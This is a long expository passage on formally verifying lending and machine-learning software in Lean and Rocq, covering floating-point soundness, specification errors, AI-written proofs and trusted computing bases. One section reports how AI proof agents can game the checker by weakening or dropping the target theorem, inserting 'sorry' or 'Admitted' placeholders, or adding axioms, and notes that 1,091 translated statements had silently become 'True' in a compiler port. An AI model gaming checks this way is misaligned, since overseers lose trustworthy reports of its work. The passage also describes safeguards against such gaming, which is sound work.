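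Even the six depend partly on arithmetic that nobody has verified. The check used Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, which the processor computes and the kernel cannot reason about. TorchLean also has a slower alternative, a definition of 32-bit arithmetic written in Lean that reproduces the rounding bit for bit.

George and colleagues compared the speed of Python and TorchLean with bit-level arithmetic on one stage of verifying a neural controller, a network that steers a physical system. In this stage, software looks for states in which the controller might be unsafe and adjusts the network to remove them. With the same starting weights and a deliberately small search, Python took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The results also differed slightly, with 9 of 10 candidate states counted as possible problems in Python and 7 of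 10 in TorchLean.

The strength of a TorchLean result therefore depends on which parts it uses:

| Part | What supports it |
|---|---|
| What the graph computes | Definitions in Lean |
| Intervals, and linear bounds for some operations | Proofs in Lean |
| Turning a model into a graph | A proof for a limited class of models |
| Importing the 30 cases | A Python script |
| Arithmetic in the 30 cases | Trust in Lean's ordinary floating point |
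| The bit-level arithmetic | A proof that its basic operations round correctly, barring overflow |
| A real chip matching the bit-level arithmetic | An assumption |

### Rounding can break a correct proof

Most solvers reason about exact real numbers, but networks deployed on real chips round, and this mismatch is a weakness of the whole field. A proof that applicant E's exact score is at least 10 would be correct, yet some servers compute 9.96 and refer E to a person.

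George and colleagues cite two papers that raise this objection. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that numerical error can be used to refute robustness claims. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that a method that is sound for the idealised network can fail for the deployed one. A rounding error rarely changes the decision for an ordinary applicant, but an attacker can search for inputs where it does.

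The competition has run into the same difficulty. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted it within that tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the region. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on the closest cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

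One way to account for rounding is to prove a larger margin than exact arithmetic would require. If rounding can change the margin by at most $\delta$, a proof that the exact margin exceeds $\delta$ also covers the deployed network. E clears the cut-off by only 0.02, far less than the worst-case error of about 0.15, so the lender rightly couldn't promise E a loan on every server. In a deep network, however, worst-case errors can add up until they exceed most margins.

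A solver can also round its own calculations outward, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This keeps the solver's rounding errors from producing a false proof. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for the tool, which came third in 2026, when it runs on an ordinary processor. The deployed network may still add its numbers in a different order, and a proof has to allow for that separately.

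Modelling the deployed arithmetic bit by bit, as TorchLean can, deals with the objection most directly, but it is slow, as the controller test showed. The model must also match the order of operations on the real chip. A network that runs entirely in whole numbers would avoid most of the problem if the solver modelled its rounding steps. The lender's exhaustive test of 4,000 combinations avoids the problem altogether because it runs the deployed program itself.

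### From the network to the whole decision

A network is usually only one part of a system, and the property that people care about concerns the whole. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split such proofs in two. Let $N$ be the network, $S$ the ordinary software around it, $W$ the world it acts in and $\Phi$ the desired property of the whole. They look for a simpler property $\psi$ of the network alone such that

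$$\psi(N) \quad \text{and} \quad \forall f:\ \psi(f) \implies \Phi(W(S(f))).$$

A solver proves the first part. People prove the second in a proof assistant, where they don't have to look inside the network.

One of their examples is a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current and the previous reading of the car's position, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The solver has to prove that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

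$$|N(x) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25.$$

The proof assistant then shows that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road forever, as long as the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Tools that analyse the network and the car together usually cover only a limited period. Daggitt and colleagues connected Vehicle, their language for such properties, to four proof assistants. They used one of these, Rocq, to prove that a simulated medical device with a neural controller is safe.

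The lender can divide its proof in the same way. A solver shows that an extra missed payment never raises the network's score. A separate proof covers the few lines of ordinary code that apply the cut-offs, and shows that a lower score never leads to a better outcome. Together they establish that an extra missed payment never improves anyone's outcome, provided the solver's answer is right.

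## Proving programs correct in Rocq and Lean

A proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle is the right tool for the separate proof about the lender's cut-off code. If the lender keeps its original formula, it needs no solver, and the whole missed-payments rule fits into a short Lean file.

### The missed-payments rule in Lean

The file contains two definitions, a theorem statement and a proof:

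```lean
def score (i m e : Int) : Int := 3 * i - 4 * m + 2 * e

def outcome (s : Int) : Int :=
  if s ≥ 10 then 2 else if s ≥ 7 then 1 else 0

theorem missed_payment_never_helps (i m e : Int) :
    outcome (score i (m + 1) e) ≤ outcome (score i m e) := by
  unfold outcome score
  repeat' split
  all_goals omega
```

Here `score` is the lender's formula for income band $i$, $m$ missed payments and $e$ years employed, and `outcome` turns a score into 2 for an approval, 1 for a referral and 0 for a decline. The theorem is that, for all whole numbers $i$, $m$ and $e$, the outcome with $m+1$ missed payments is no better than the outcome with $m$. The proof is everything after the word `by`.

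On paper the argument is short. Let $s$ be the score with $m$ missed payments. One more missed payment lowers it to $s - 4$, and the lender then does one of three things:

- It approves the application. Then $s - 4 \ge 10$, so $s$ is at least 14, and the lender would have approved it without the extra missed payment too.
- It refers the application. Then $s - 4 \ge 7$, so $s$ is at least 11, and the applicant would otherwise have got the loan.
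- It declines the application. No outcome is worse than that, so there is nothing to prove.

The Lean proof is less elegant. `unfold` replaces the two names with their definitions, `split` separates the nine combinations of old and new outcome, and `omega`, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic, proves each case. For example, an old decline with a new approval would need $s < 7$ and $s - 4 \ge 10$, which is impossible.

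These commands are tactics. A tactic replaces the current goal with zero, one or several new goals, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAIN*. Tactics can be large programs with bugs of their own, so they have to produce a complete proof in a small logical language, and the kernel checks every step. A bug in `omega` could make it fail to prove a true statement, but a correct kernel would still reject any supposed proof of a false one.

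The stronger claim that an extra missed payment always makes the outcome worse is false, because an applicant whose score fell from 20 to 16 would still get the loan. If the lender tried to prove it, `omega` would fail on the case with two approvals, and Lean would reject the proof. A rejection doesn't show that a statement is false, though, because Rocq also rejects a proof that uses the wrong name for a lemma or leaves a case unfinished.

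The theorem would still hold if a programmer had typed 2 instead of 4 as the weight on missed payments. To catch that mistake, the lender would also need to prove that the scoring program computes the policy document's formula for every applicant.

### When an AI agent writes the proof

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file. If an AI agent can edit the file, someone also has to check that the statement is still the intended one. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) points out that an agent could satisfy the checker by dropping or weakening the target lemma. An agent could also insert a placeholder (`sorry` in Lean, `Admitted` in Rocq) that makes the system accept a theorem without a proof, or add an axiom that assumes the result.

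Careful projects therefore settle the theorem statement before the agent starts. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept a proof only if the theorem and the surrounding generated code match the original byte for byte. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and they allow only its three standard ones, which rules out placeholder proofs. They then recheck each accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

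Their tool verifies programs written in Rust, an ordinary programming language, by translating them into Lean. One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. It uses a loop that takes the last digit off the number and adds it to the end of the result:

| Digits left | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The specification defines digit reversal separately and requires the program to return the reversed number for every 32-bit input, or 0 if that number doesn't fit into 32 bits. The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after each pass through the loop, because nobody can prove this by listing inputs of every length. Here, the invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current row would give the right answer. It holds in the top row, each pass preserves it, and no digits are left in the bottom row, so the result must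 be right.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, found this invariant itself and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes. Lean rejected its first two submissions and accepted the third. Agents usually work by submitting a proof, reading the error and revising. Zhou and colleagues found that the error message matters. Rocq's command-line errors often identify the failing step without showing what remained to be proved, so their agent adds that information and reports errors from several branches at once. It proved more than 90% of a sample of Rocq theorems, about as many as general-purpose coding agents did, at 17% to 49% lower cost.

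### Why a trained network has no short proof

The proof on paper needed only one fact about the formula, that each missed payment lowers the score by 4. A network usually offers no such fact. Consider a tiny one in which the score depends on missed payments as follows:

$$\text{score} = 16 - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(m) + 6\,\mathrm{relu}(m-2).$$

It gives 16, 12 and 8 for zero, one and two missed payments, but 10 for three. The third missed payment turns a referral into an approval. Tests on applicants with up to two missed payments would pass, because the last term is zero for those applicants.

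For a network with one hidden layer, write $w_j$ for the weight from missed payments to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ for the weight from that unit to the score. While no unit switches on or off, each extra missed payment changes the score by

$$\sum_{j\ \text{on}} v_j w_j.$$

The proof has to show that this sum is never positive for any set of units an applicant could switch on. The formula has just one term, −4, but the number of possible on/off patterns can double with every extra unit. A solver can handle many patterns together, but the kernel must still check every case that remains. Building the network in Lean, as George and colleagues do, doesn't remove any of those cases.

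The lender could avoid the problem by training the network so that no $w_j$ is positive and no $v_j$ is negative. Every term in the sum is then zero or negative, and so is the sum. A short proof covers every network with those signs. The restriction may make the network less accurate, because it also excludes many harmless patterns.

### Which parts of a lending system to prove

Most of the programs that check a decision are good candidates for a complete proof, even when the classifier is not.

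| Part | A theorem worth proving |
|---|---|
| Rule engine | For every input, the program's outcome is the one the written policy requires |
| Runtime monitor | It blocks every decision that violates a stated condition, and no others |
| Log verifier | It accepts a log only if every digest matches its record |
| Replay checker | It reports a match only if all the compared fields are equal |
| Learned weights | Only selected properties, such as the missed-payments rule |

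The rule engine, monitor, log verifier and replay checker are short programs, and a few lines are enough to define what each should do. Proving that they meet these definitions would rule out real mistakes, such as that of Liu's first replay verifier, which compared only summary statistics.

A short proof about the log verifier shows that nobody can alter a record without detection unless they can break the hash function or change the final digest. Suppose the verifier accepts two hash chains of equal length that start from the same value and end in the same digest. If the inputs to the hash function at the last link differ, they are two inputs with the same digest, which breaks the hash function. If they are identical, so are the last records and the digests before them, and the same argument applies one link further back. Continuing to the start of the chains either turns up two different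 inputs with the same digest or shows that the logs are identical. The proof covers logs of any length, but no proof assistant can establish that SHA-256 is hard to break.

The learned weights are different because nobody can specify what they should be. The lender wants a network that approves people who will repay, but no formula defines that group. If one did, the lender could use it instead of the network.

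### Earlier proofs about learning systems

Researchers have proved useful things about machine learning in proof assistants without proving that a trained model is right.

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) describes Certigrad, a training system built in Lean. Training repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which the error (the "loss") grows fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Certigrad trains models that include random steps, so it has to estimate the gradient from random samples. The main theorem is that the estimate $\hat g$ is right on average:

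$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the expected loss. A missing term in the gradient code would make this false. In an ordinary system, the same bug might only make training somewhat worse, and nobody might notice. The theorem doesn't show that training ends with an accurate model.

*Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019) cites MLCert, a system that Bagnall and Stewart built in Coq to prove bounds on a classifier's accuracy. These generalisation bounds limit how much worse the classifier can do on new cases than on the cases used to measure it. In the simplest bound of this type, the true error rate exceeds the rate on $n$ held-out cases by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If the lender's network gets 5% of 10,000 held-out cases wrong, its true error rate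 is at most 6.2%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee depends on future applicants resembling those in the sample, which a recession could change. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) formalises more advanced bounds in Lean, based on how flexible a whole family of models is.

Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), cited in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), used Coq to certify explanations of monotonic classifiers, in which a better input never leads to a worse outcome. Each explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the outcome, whatever the other inputs are. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm for computing one. It tries to free each input in turn, letting it take any value, and checks whether the outcome stays the same when all the freed inputs are at their worst values and when they are all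 at their best.

Applicant F is in income band 9, has missed one payment and has been in the job for three years. F scores 27 − 4 + 6 = 29 and gets the loan. In this example, income bands run from 1 to 10, missed payments from 0 to 9 and years employed from 0 to 39.

1. With zero years employed, F would score 23, and with 39 years, 101. Both scores mean approval, so the program frees this input.
2. With nine missed payments and zero years, F would score −9. The program therefore keeps missed payments fixed at one.
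3. In income band 1 with zero years, F would score −1, so the program keeps the band fixed at 9.

F's income band and single missed payment therefore guarantee approval, however long F has been in the job. The program had to test only extreme values because every other applicant's outcome lies between the outcomes at those extremes. A Coq proof can establish that the method is correct for every monotonic classifier, but somebody still has to show that the lender's classifier is monotonic.

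### From person-years to dollars

Proofs about whole programs used to take a lot of work. A well-known example is the proof for CompCert, a compiler that turns C programs into machine instructions. The proof rules out compiler bugs that could, for example, change "at least 10" to "more than 10" in the lender's running program even though the source code was right. According to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), CompCert's first verified version took about three person-years of work over five years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

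seL4, the verified core of an operating system, is another landmark. Zhou and colleagues note that in large projects, proofs are often as long as the program or much longer. They also cite an AI prover for seL4 that proved 77% of theorems on average, but only about 20% of those whose human-written proofs were longer than ten lines.

In September 2025, AI models were still poor at writing programs and proving them correct in Lean. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. Most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines, and the models usually had five attempts per task. Between them, the models solved 26.8% of the 2,361 Lean tasks, and the best single model, GPT-5, solved 17.9%. The models did much better in Dafny, whose verifier finds many of the proof steps itself, solving 82.2%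 of the tasks between them.

By October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues had reported proofs of all 1,325 theorems from VeriContest, a collection of 1,007 competitive-programming problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. A second run, which tried a cheaper model first, cost about $643. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check.

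The team works for Asymptotic, a company that verifies software for customers, so it has an interest in showing that proofs are cheap. This is little reason to doubt the proofs, which anyone with the files can recheck, but more reason to be cautious about applying the price to other software. The benchmark supplied the specifications and programs, and the agents wrote only the proofs. When the benchmark's developers asked GPT-5.5 to write specifications from plain-English descriptions, it succeeded on the first attempt for only 48% of problems. Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how much of their result applies to customers' code, where they have to write specifications from scratch.

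The jump from 26.8% to 100% also exaggerates the models' progress, because the 2025 models had to write the programs as well and got far less feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues showed how much feedback matters by giving Opus 5.5 the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs, for Verus, another Rust verifier. The model solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten.

In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report that their prover proved or disproved the statements in all 189 tasks of VERINA, an established collection. It did worse on a harder test, which the team built from programming problems by having AI agents write Rust programs, translate them into Lean and state properties of them. With 30 minutes for each statement, the prover proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of statements about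 edge cases and 31.0% of explicit contracts, which spell out what a program requires and guarantees.

The time limit probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since nine in ten VeriContest proofs took less than nine minutes. Differences in the statements to be proved may matter more. Experts reviewed the VeriContest statements, while AI agents wrote those in the harder test, and some of the unproved ones may be false. In that respect, the harder test may be closer to what a lender would face if it asked an agent to specify its old scoring code.

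### Porting a verified compiler in six weeks

In a much larger project, Wang and colleagues moved the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean. One expert directed many AI agents working in parallel from 11 August to 24 September 2026, and they completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations (theorems and similar items that needed a proof). The resulting theorem is that if a C program compiles successfully and avoids operations that the language leaves undefined, the compiled program does only what the C program allows.

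The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. The translated files compiled without errors. Other agents then compared them with the Rocq originals and found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`. Lean would have accepted a one-step proof of each, which would have established nothing about the compiler.

That was the first of 11 broad rounds of review. Getting the statements right through review and repair used about 59% of the project's recorded tokens, more than twice the roughly 27% used in the main proof stage.

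Two errors still got through. In one, a theorem about floating-point numbers was missing the assumptions that limit which number formats it covers. An agent that couldn't prove the theorem found a counterexample and proved in Lean that it was valid. This gave the team a good reason to correct the statement, which a failed proof search would not have done.

Only three of the expert's 1,071 substantive messages gave technical direction, and one of those was a tentative suggestion that an agent corrected. The other 1,068 assigned work, checked progress or discussed technical questions. That is a large reduction in expert labour, but the port followed CompCert's existing design, theorem statements and human proofs, which Wang and colleagues estimate took several dozen person-years.

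### New designs, concurrency and upkeep

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an agent could extend the compiler. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 active hours to make compiled programs run faster without losing the correctness theorem. Working on the Lean version, it designed three new optimisations and proved them correct, including one that reorders instructions. The test programs took 11.7% less time to run than when compiled with the original CompCert. Compilation took about twice as long, though most of that slowdown was already present in the Lean port. This is evidence that agents can design as well as translate, but the correctness theorem already existed, and for a new lending system somebody would first have to decide what the theorem should be.

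VeriContest's problems and CompCert also leave out concurrency, which means several programs running at once. Suppose the scoring program reads that B has missed one payment, another program changes the figure to two, and the scoring program then saves a score of 9, based on the old figure, next to the new one. Both programs met their own specifications, but the record is wrong. A proof has to cover every order in which the programs' steps can occur, and two programs with ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders.

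Kan and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents can write proofs of this kind. They removed the proofs from the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79.2% of them on the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. It also proved 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, including the locks that would prevent the error in B's record.

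Experts had already designed Iris and written every statement. Their proofs had been public for years, so the model could have seen them during training. Kan and colleagues reply that the new proofs differed from the old ones except in trivial cases. The model also proved 72 lemmas for an unfinished Lean version of Iris. There were no Lean proofs to copy, but Rocq proofs of the same mathematics existed.

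Changes to the lending rules can also affect the proof. If the lender lowers its approval cut-off from 10 to 9, someone edits one number and the Lean proof of the missed-payments rule works unchanged. But if the lender adds a rule that a person must review every application with three or more missed payments, the theorem becomes false. Applicant C, who has missed two payments, scores 5 and gets a decline. With a third missed payment, C would get a referral, which is a better outcome. No agent can repair the proof of a false theorem, so the lender has to decide which of the two rules to keep.

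After retraining, the formula is much easier to verify again than the network. If the lender refits the formula's weights each month, it can prove once that the rule holds for any formula that subtracts a fixed, non-negative number of points per missed payment. After each refit, a program only has to check that this number isn't negative. For an unrestricted network, last month's result doesn't apply to the new weights, so the lender has to run the solver again and may find that the rule no longer holds.

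## What a checked proof leaves open

Even after Lean accepts the proof of the missed-payments rule, applicant B still needs to know whether the program that handled the application follows the lender's policy. The theorem may not match the policy, the definitions in the Lean file may differ from the program the lender runs, and the software that program runs on may have bugs. The policy may also depend on a word such as "creditworthy" that nobody can define formally.

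### When the specification is wrong

The lender's Lean file uses whole numbers that can be negative (`Int`). Suppose it used natural numbers (`Nat`) instead, which seems reasonable because nobody has a negative number of missed payments. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. An applicant in income band 1 with two missed payments and five years in the job should score 3 − 8 + 10 = 5 and be declined. With natural numbers, 3 − 8 becomes 0, the score becomes 10 and the applicant gets the loan. The missed-payments theorem is still true for this version, so Lean would accept a proof of it, and the proof wouldn't reveal the wrong score.

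Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found many mistakes of this kind in CLEVER, a published collection of 161 small programming problems that tests whether AI can write programs and prove them correct in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a human-written formal specification. Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents on the collection and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 entries. They sent every finding to CLEVER's creators, who accepted them all.

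Traps in Lean's notation affected 48 of the 80 specifications. Four of these involved natural numbers. The most common trap, with 15 cases, was confusing "and" with "if … then". In lending terms, the condition "if an applicant scores at least 10, the outcome is approval" becomes "every applicant scores at least 10, and the outcome is approval". Applicant C scores 5, so no program can satisfy the second version. In 21 specifications, the formal statement described the wrong task. One cipher specification requires decrypting the text instead of encrypting it, and another requires the smallest prime number instead of the largest.

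Proving programs correct exposed only about half of these errors. The agents that Sosso and colleagues tested each produced accepted proofs against 24 to 34 of the flawed specifications. Weak specifications were the most likely to go undetected, because a program can satisfy them without doing the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct for 13 of the 17 entries whose errors weakened the specification, but for only 21 of the other 64 flawed entries.

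The audit relied on Claude to classify the entries, but the other two models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, between them flagged 77 of the 81 that Claude's runs had marked as flawed (the 80, plus one with a faulty helper function). This overlap and the authors' agreement make the count credible for CLEVER, but they don't show that half of all specifications are wrong.

In 13 more entries, the specification was sound but the English description allowed another reading. In one, the task is to find a root of a polynomial, but the description doesn't specify whether an approximate root is acceptable. A lender's policy has many ambiguous phrases like this, such as "two years employed", which could mean two completed years or two years after rounding.

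### Testing a specification before proving anything

The easiest remedy is to run the specification on examples. The lender takes some past files, has a person work out the right outcome for each, and confirms that the specification accepts that outcome and rejects the others. For B, it should accept a referral and reject both an approval and a decline. This test exposes the "and" mistake immediately, because the faulty specification rejects every outcome for C. It exposes the natural-number mistake only if the examples include somebody who loses more points for missed payments than they gain for income. Generating inputs at random helps but isn't enough. According to Sosso and colleagues, earlier random testing of CLEVER's specifications flagged only 18 entries.

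Software can also search for particular weaknesses. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, lists eight situations in which a proof gives false assurance. Four of them could easily occur in a lender's rules:

| Weakness | Lending example | What to search for |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are too weak | The missed-payments rule allows a weight of 2 instead of 4 | A changed program that still passes every check |
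| A rule never applies | "Scores above 120 need a second reviewer", when the highest possible score is 108 | An applicant who triggers the rule |
| Two rules conflict | A person must review anyone with three missed payments, but an extra missed payment must never help | Applicants for whom no outcomes satisfy both rules |
| The rules leave a choice open | "Decline low scores", without a cut-off | An applicant with two permitted outcomes |

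The search in the first row is called mutation testing. Programmers make a small change to the program, such as replacing a 4 with a 2, and see whether any proof or test fails. If none does, the specification doesn't constrain that part of the program.

No search can determine whether a formal rule means what the English means. In Shashank's method, two AI models translate each requirement separately, and a solver then looks for a case on which the translations disagree. A person judges the case without having to read either formula. For example, if the translations of "two years employed" differ, the solver might produce an applicant who has been in the job for 19 months, and the person would decide how many years that counts as.

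Shashank tested this on specifications for four hardware designs. Only 44 of 98 AI translations had the intended meaning. When a prover checked designs against the unmodified translations, it certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%), while the full method certified none. All 45 disagreements between translators revealed a real error.

Agreement between translators was much weaker evidence. In one programming task, a gift card had a cap of $500 and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The request told the program to reject a load "that would take it over" the cap, but didn't specify whether the bonus counted. Shashank's reference reading was the literal one, which excludes the bonus. Both translators included it, as did all three models that wrote the code, so the method certified three programs that violated the reference reading. Another translator, told to use the interpretation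 nobody had chosen, exposed the problem. All the translators were Claude models, which may have made a shared misreading more likely. For a lending policy, a loan officer who knows how the lender applies it would be a better second reader than another copy of the same model.

People also have to review many of the translated requirements themselves. On the reference hardware designs, the acceptance rules that produced no false certificates automatically passed at most 31 of 104 requirements, leaving at least 73 for someone to check. That is a lot of work for a large chip, but a lender with a dozen rules could probably review them in an afternoon.

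### When the model differs from the running program

Suppose the lender's production program is written in C and counts missed payments by looking for the letter M in a payment history such as "PPMPP". To prove anything about this program in Lean, someone has to translate it first. *A Trust Ledger and an Execution Check for CPG-Based C-to-Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Singavarapu and Bhatt, 2026) describes an automatic translator that got this kind of code wrong. In C, a single character is a number, but the translator turned it into text, and a number never equals a piece of text. In three tests, a loop that should have counted three, two and zero matching letters returned zero each time.

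With this bug, everyone in the Lean version of the lender's program would have zero missed payments. The missed-payments rule would then be trivially true, because changing a P to an M would have no effect. Lean would accept the proof even if the C program added four points for each missed payment instead of subtracting them.

The translator had other silent errors. It turned a loop that always runs at least once into one that might not run at all, and it mishandled functions that take a variable number of arguments. Singavarapu and Bhatt had measured progress by how much code the tool translated without leaving a gap. These errors left no gaps, so the measure didn't change when they appeared or the researchers fixed them. On SQLite, a widely used database, the tool translated 5,222 of 8,602 functions without gaps. The researchers don't claim those translations are correct, and they hadn't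 yet set up a systematic comparison with the compiled database.

To catch such errors, they run the translation and the compiled C program on the same inputs and compare the results. They also keep the faulty versions as test cases so that the same error can't return unnoticed.

Shashank ran a similar comparison on the compiler that turns formal requirements into hardware monitors. He defined in Lean what each monitor should compute, then simulated the generated monitors on random inputs. He found three compiler defects, none of which affected the requirements used in his own studies. After he fixed them, the monitors and the Lean definitions agreed on all 1,747,852 clock cycles compared.

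He also measured how sensitive this comparison was by making small changes to the generated hardware code. The comparison detected 1,436 of 1,840 changes, but only 14 of 120 for monitors that handle text. Perfect agreement over a million cycles is therefore good evidence for the simpler monitors but weak evidence for those that handle text.

### Cedar: a proved model beside a tested program

Amazon manages this gap in Cedar, a language for access rules such as "members of the credit team may read loan files". Cedar's engine returns "allow" or "deny" for each request, so it is a handwritten classifier. A wrong "allow" could expose B's payment history to a stranger.

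*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the development process:

1. The team writes a small, readable model of the engine in a proof assistant and proves properties of it. One property is that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. Another concerns the validator, which examines rules before anyone uses them. If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating that rule can't cause certain errors, such as adding a number to a piece of text.
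2. The team writes the production engine separately in Rust, a language suited to fast programs.
3. A test program generates random rules and requests, runs both versions and reports any difference.
4. For parts that have no model, such as the parser that reads the rules, the team tests general properties. For example, printing a rule and reading it back should give the same rule.

While working on the proofs, the team found and fixed four bugs in the validator. The two kinds of testing led to another 21 fixes in various parts of Cedar, so the proofs alone would have left real bugs in the product. The counts are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the tests covered much more code, including parts that had no proofs.

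Comparing the model with the engine would not reveal an error if the people who wrote them had misunderstood a rule in the same way, because the two versions would agree. A person therefore still has to read the model, which is feasible because it leaves out everything that makes the production engine fast.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026), the chief architect of Lean, recommends a stricter version of the same idea. A slow but obviously correct program would serve as the specification for a fast one, and AI would prove the two equivalent. The proof would cover every input, whereas Cedar's tests cover only the inputs they generate. Microsoft engineers take another route for SymCrypt, the company's core cryptographic library. According to a presentation from Lean, they use a tool called Aeneas to translate ordinary Rust code into Lean, then prove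 properties of the translation. The proofs apply to the production code as long as Aeneas translates it faithfully.

The lender can do better than random testing without another proof. If the production program mishandled just one of the 4,000 possible combinations of inputs, 10,000 random tests would miss the fault about 8% of the time:

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4000}\right)^{10000} \approx 0.08.$$

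Running the Lean formula and the production program on all 4,000 combinations would certainly find it, and would take less time.

### Bugs in the software underneath

Every proof about a running program depends on a trusted computing base, which is the code, hardware and assumptions that the proof doesn't check but that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. For a program written in Lean, this includes the kernel that accepted the proof, the compiler that produced the executable, and the runtime, which handles tasks such as allocating memory and reading files.

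A compression library called lean-zip put this to the test. De Moura describes how AI converted zlib, a widely used C library, to Lean with little human guidance. It wrote a readable Lean version, ran the original library's tests on it, and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing the result returns the original:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d)) = d$$

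for any data $d$ smaller than one gigabyte, at every compression level.

This theorem doesn't show that the compressed output is smaller than the input, because a compressor and decompressor that only copied their input would also satisfy it. It also covers decompression only for files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a test with such files. The blogger gave a Claude agent a copy of lean-zip and tools for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. 16 fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours.

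The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, partly because Lean's design rules out many such errors even in programs without theorems. They did find two bugs outside the verified code.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of its contents. If the header of a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes, lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks the size in the header against the actual file.

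The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes, the extra 24 being for its own records. It does this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after $2^{64} - 1$. If a file claims the largest possible size, the result is

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read up to $2^{64} - 1$ bytes into them, overwriting the memory after them. Attackers often exploit such errors to take over a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared. The compression theorem remained true because it concerns the program's mathematical definition, not the C++ code that reserves its memory.

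De Moura's case for verified software holds up fairly well against this result. He argues that proof provides a guarantee, whereas testing provides confidence, and that AI now writes code faster than people can review it. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel AI agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000, and that nobody has proved correct. Lean-zip's verified code withstood more than 100 million attempts to break it, which few handwritten compression libraries could do. But he also writes that machines check proofs "with no room for error", and a reader could easily take that to cover the whole program, when the guarantee applies only to the parts that have theorems and depends on the runtime.

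The lean-zip results fit an older pattern. The blog post cites 2011 tests of C compilers, in which researchers found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

People can reduce the trusted computing base, but they can't eliminate it. Lean's users can guard against kernel errors by rechecking a proof with independent kernels written in other programming languages, where any disagreement would point to a bug. Rechecking wouldn't have caught the memory error, which had nothing to do with checking proofs. SampCert is a verified library that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy. Its developers avoid Lean's compiler by extracting the code they deploy with their own tool, which they then have to trust, as Lean's presentation acknowledges.

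For the lender, the riskiest part is probably the code that reads payslips and credit reports, because it handles files from outside and is hard to specify. The lender should limit file sizes before this code runs, fuzz the complete program, and keep a list of the components that no proof covers. The comparison over all 4,000 combinations would catch a compiler or runtime bug that changed any of those outcomes, but not one that needs a malicious file to trigger it.

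### Concepts without a formal definition

Even a perfect specification of the lender's formula wouldn't define "creditworthy", because nobody can write a formula for who will repay. A classifier that reads medical scans has a similar problem with "tumour". Whether a patient has a tumour is a fact about tissue, and two patients could have nearly identical scans when only one of them is ill, in which case no condition on the pixels could be right for both.

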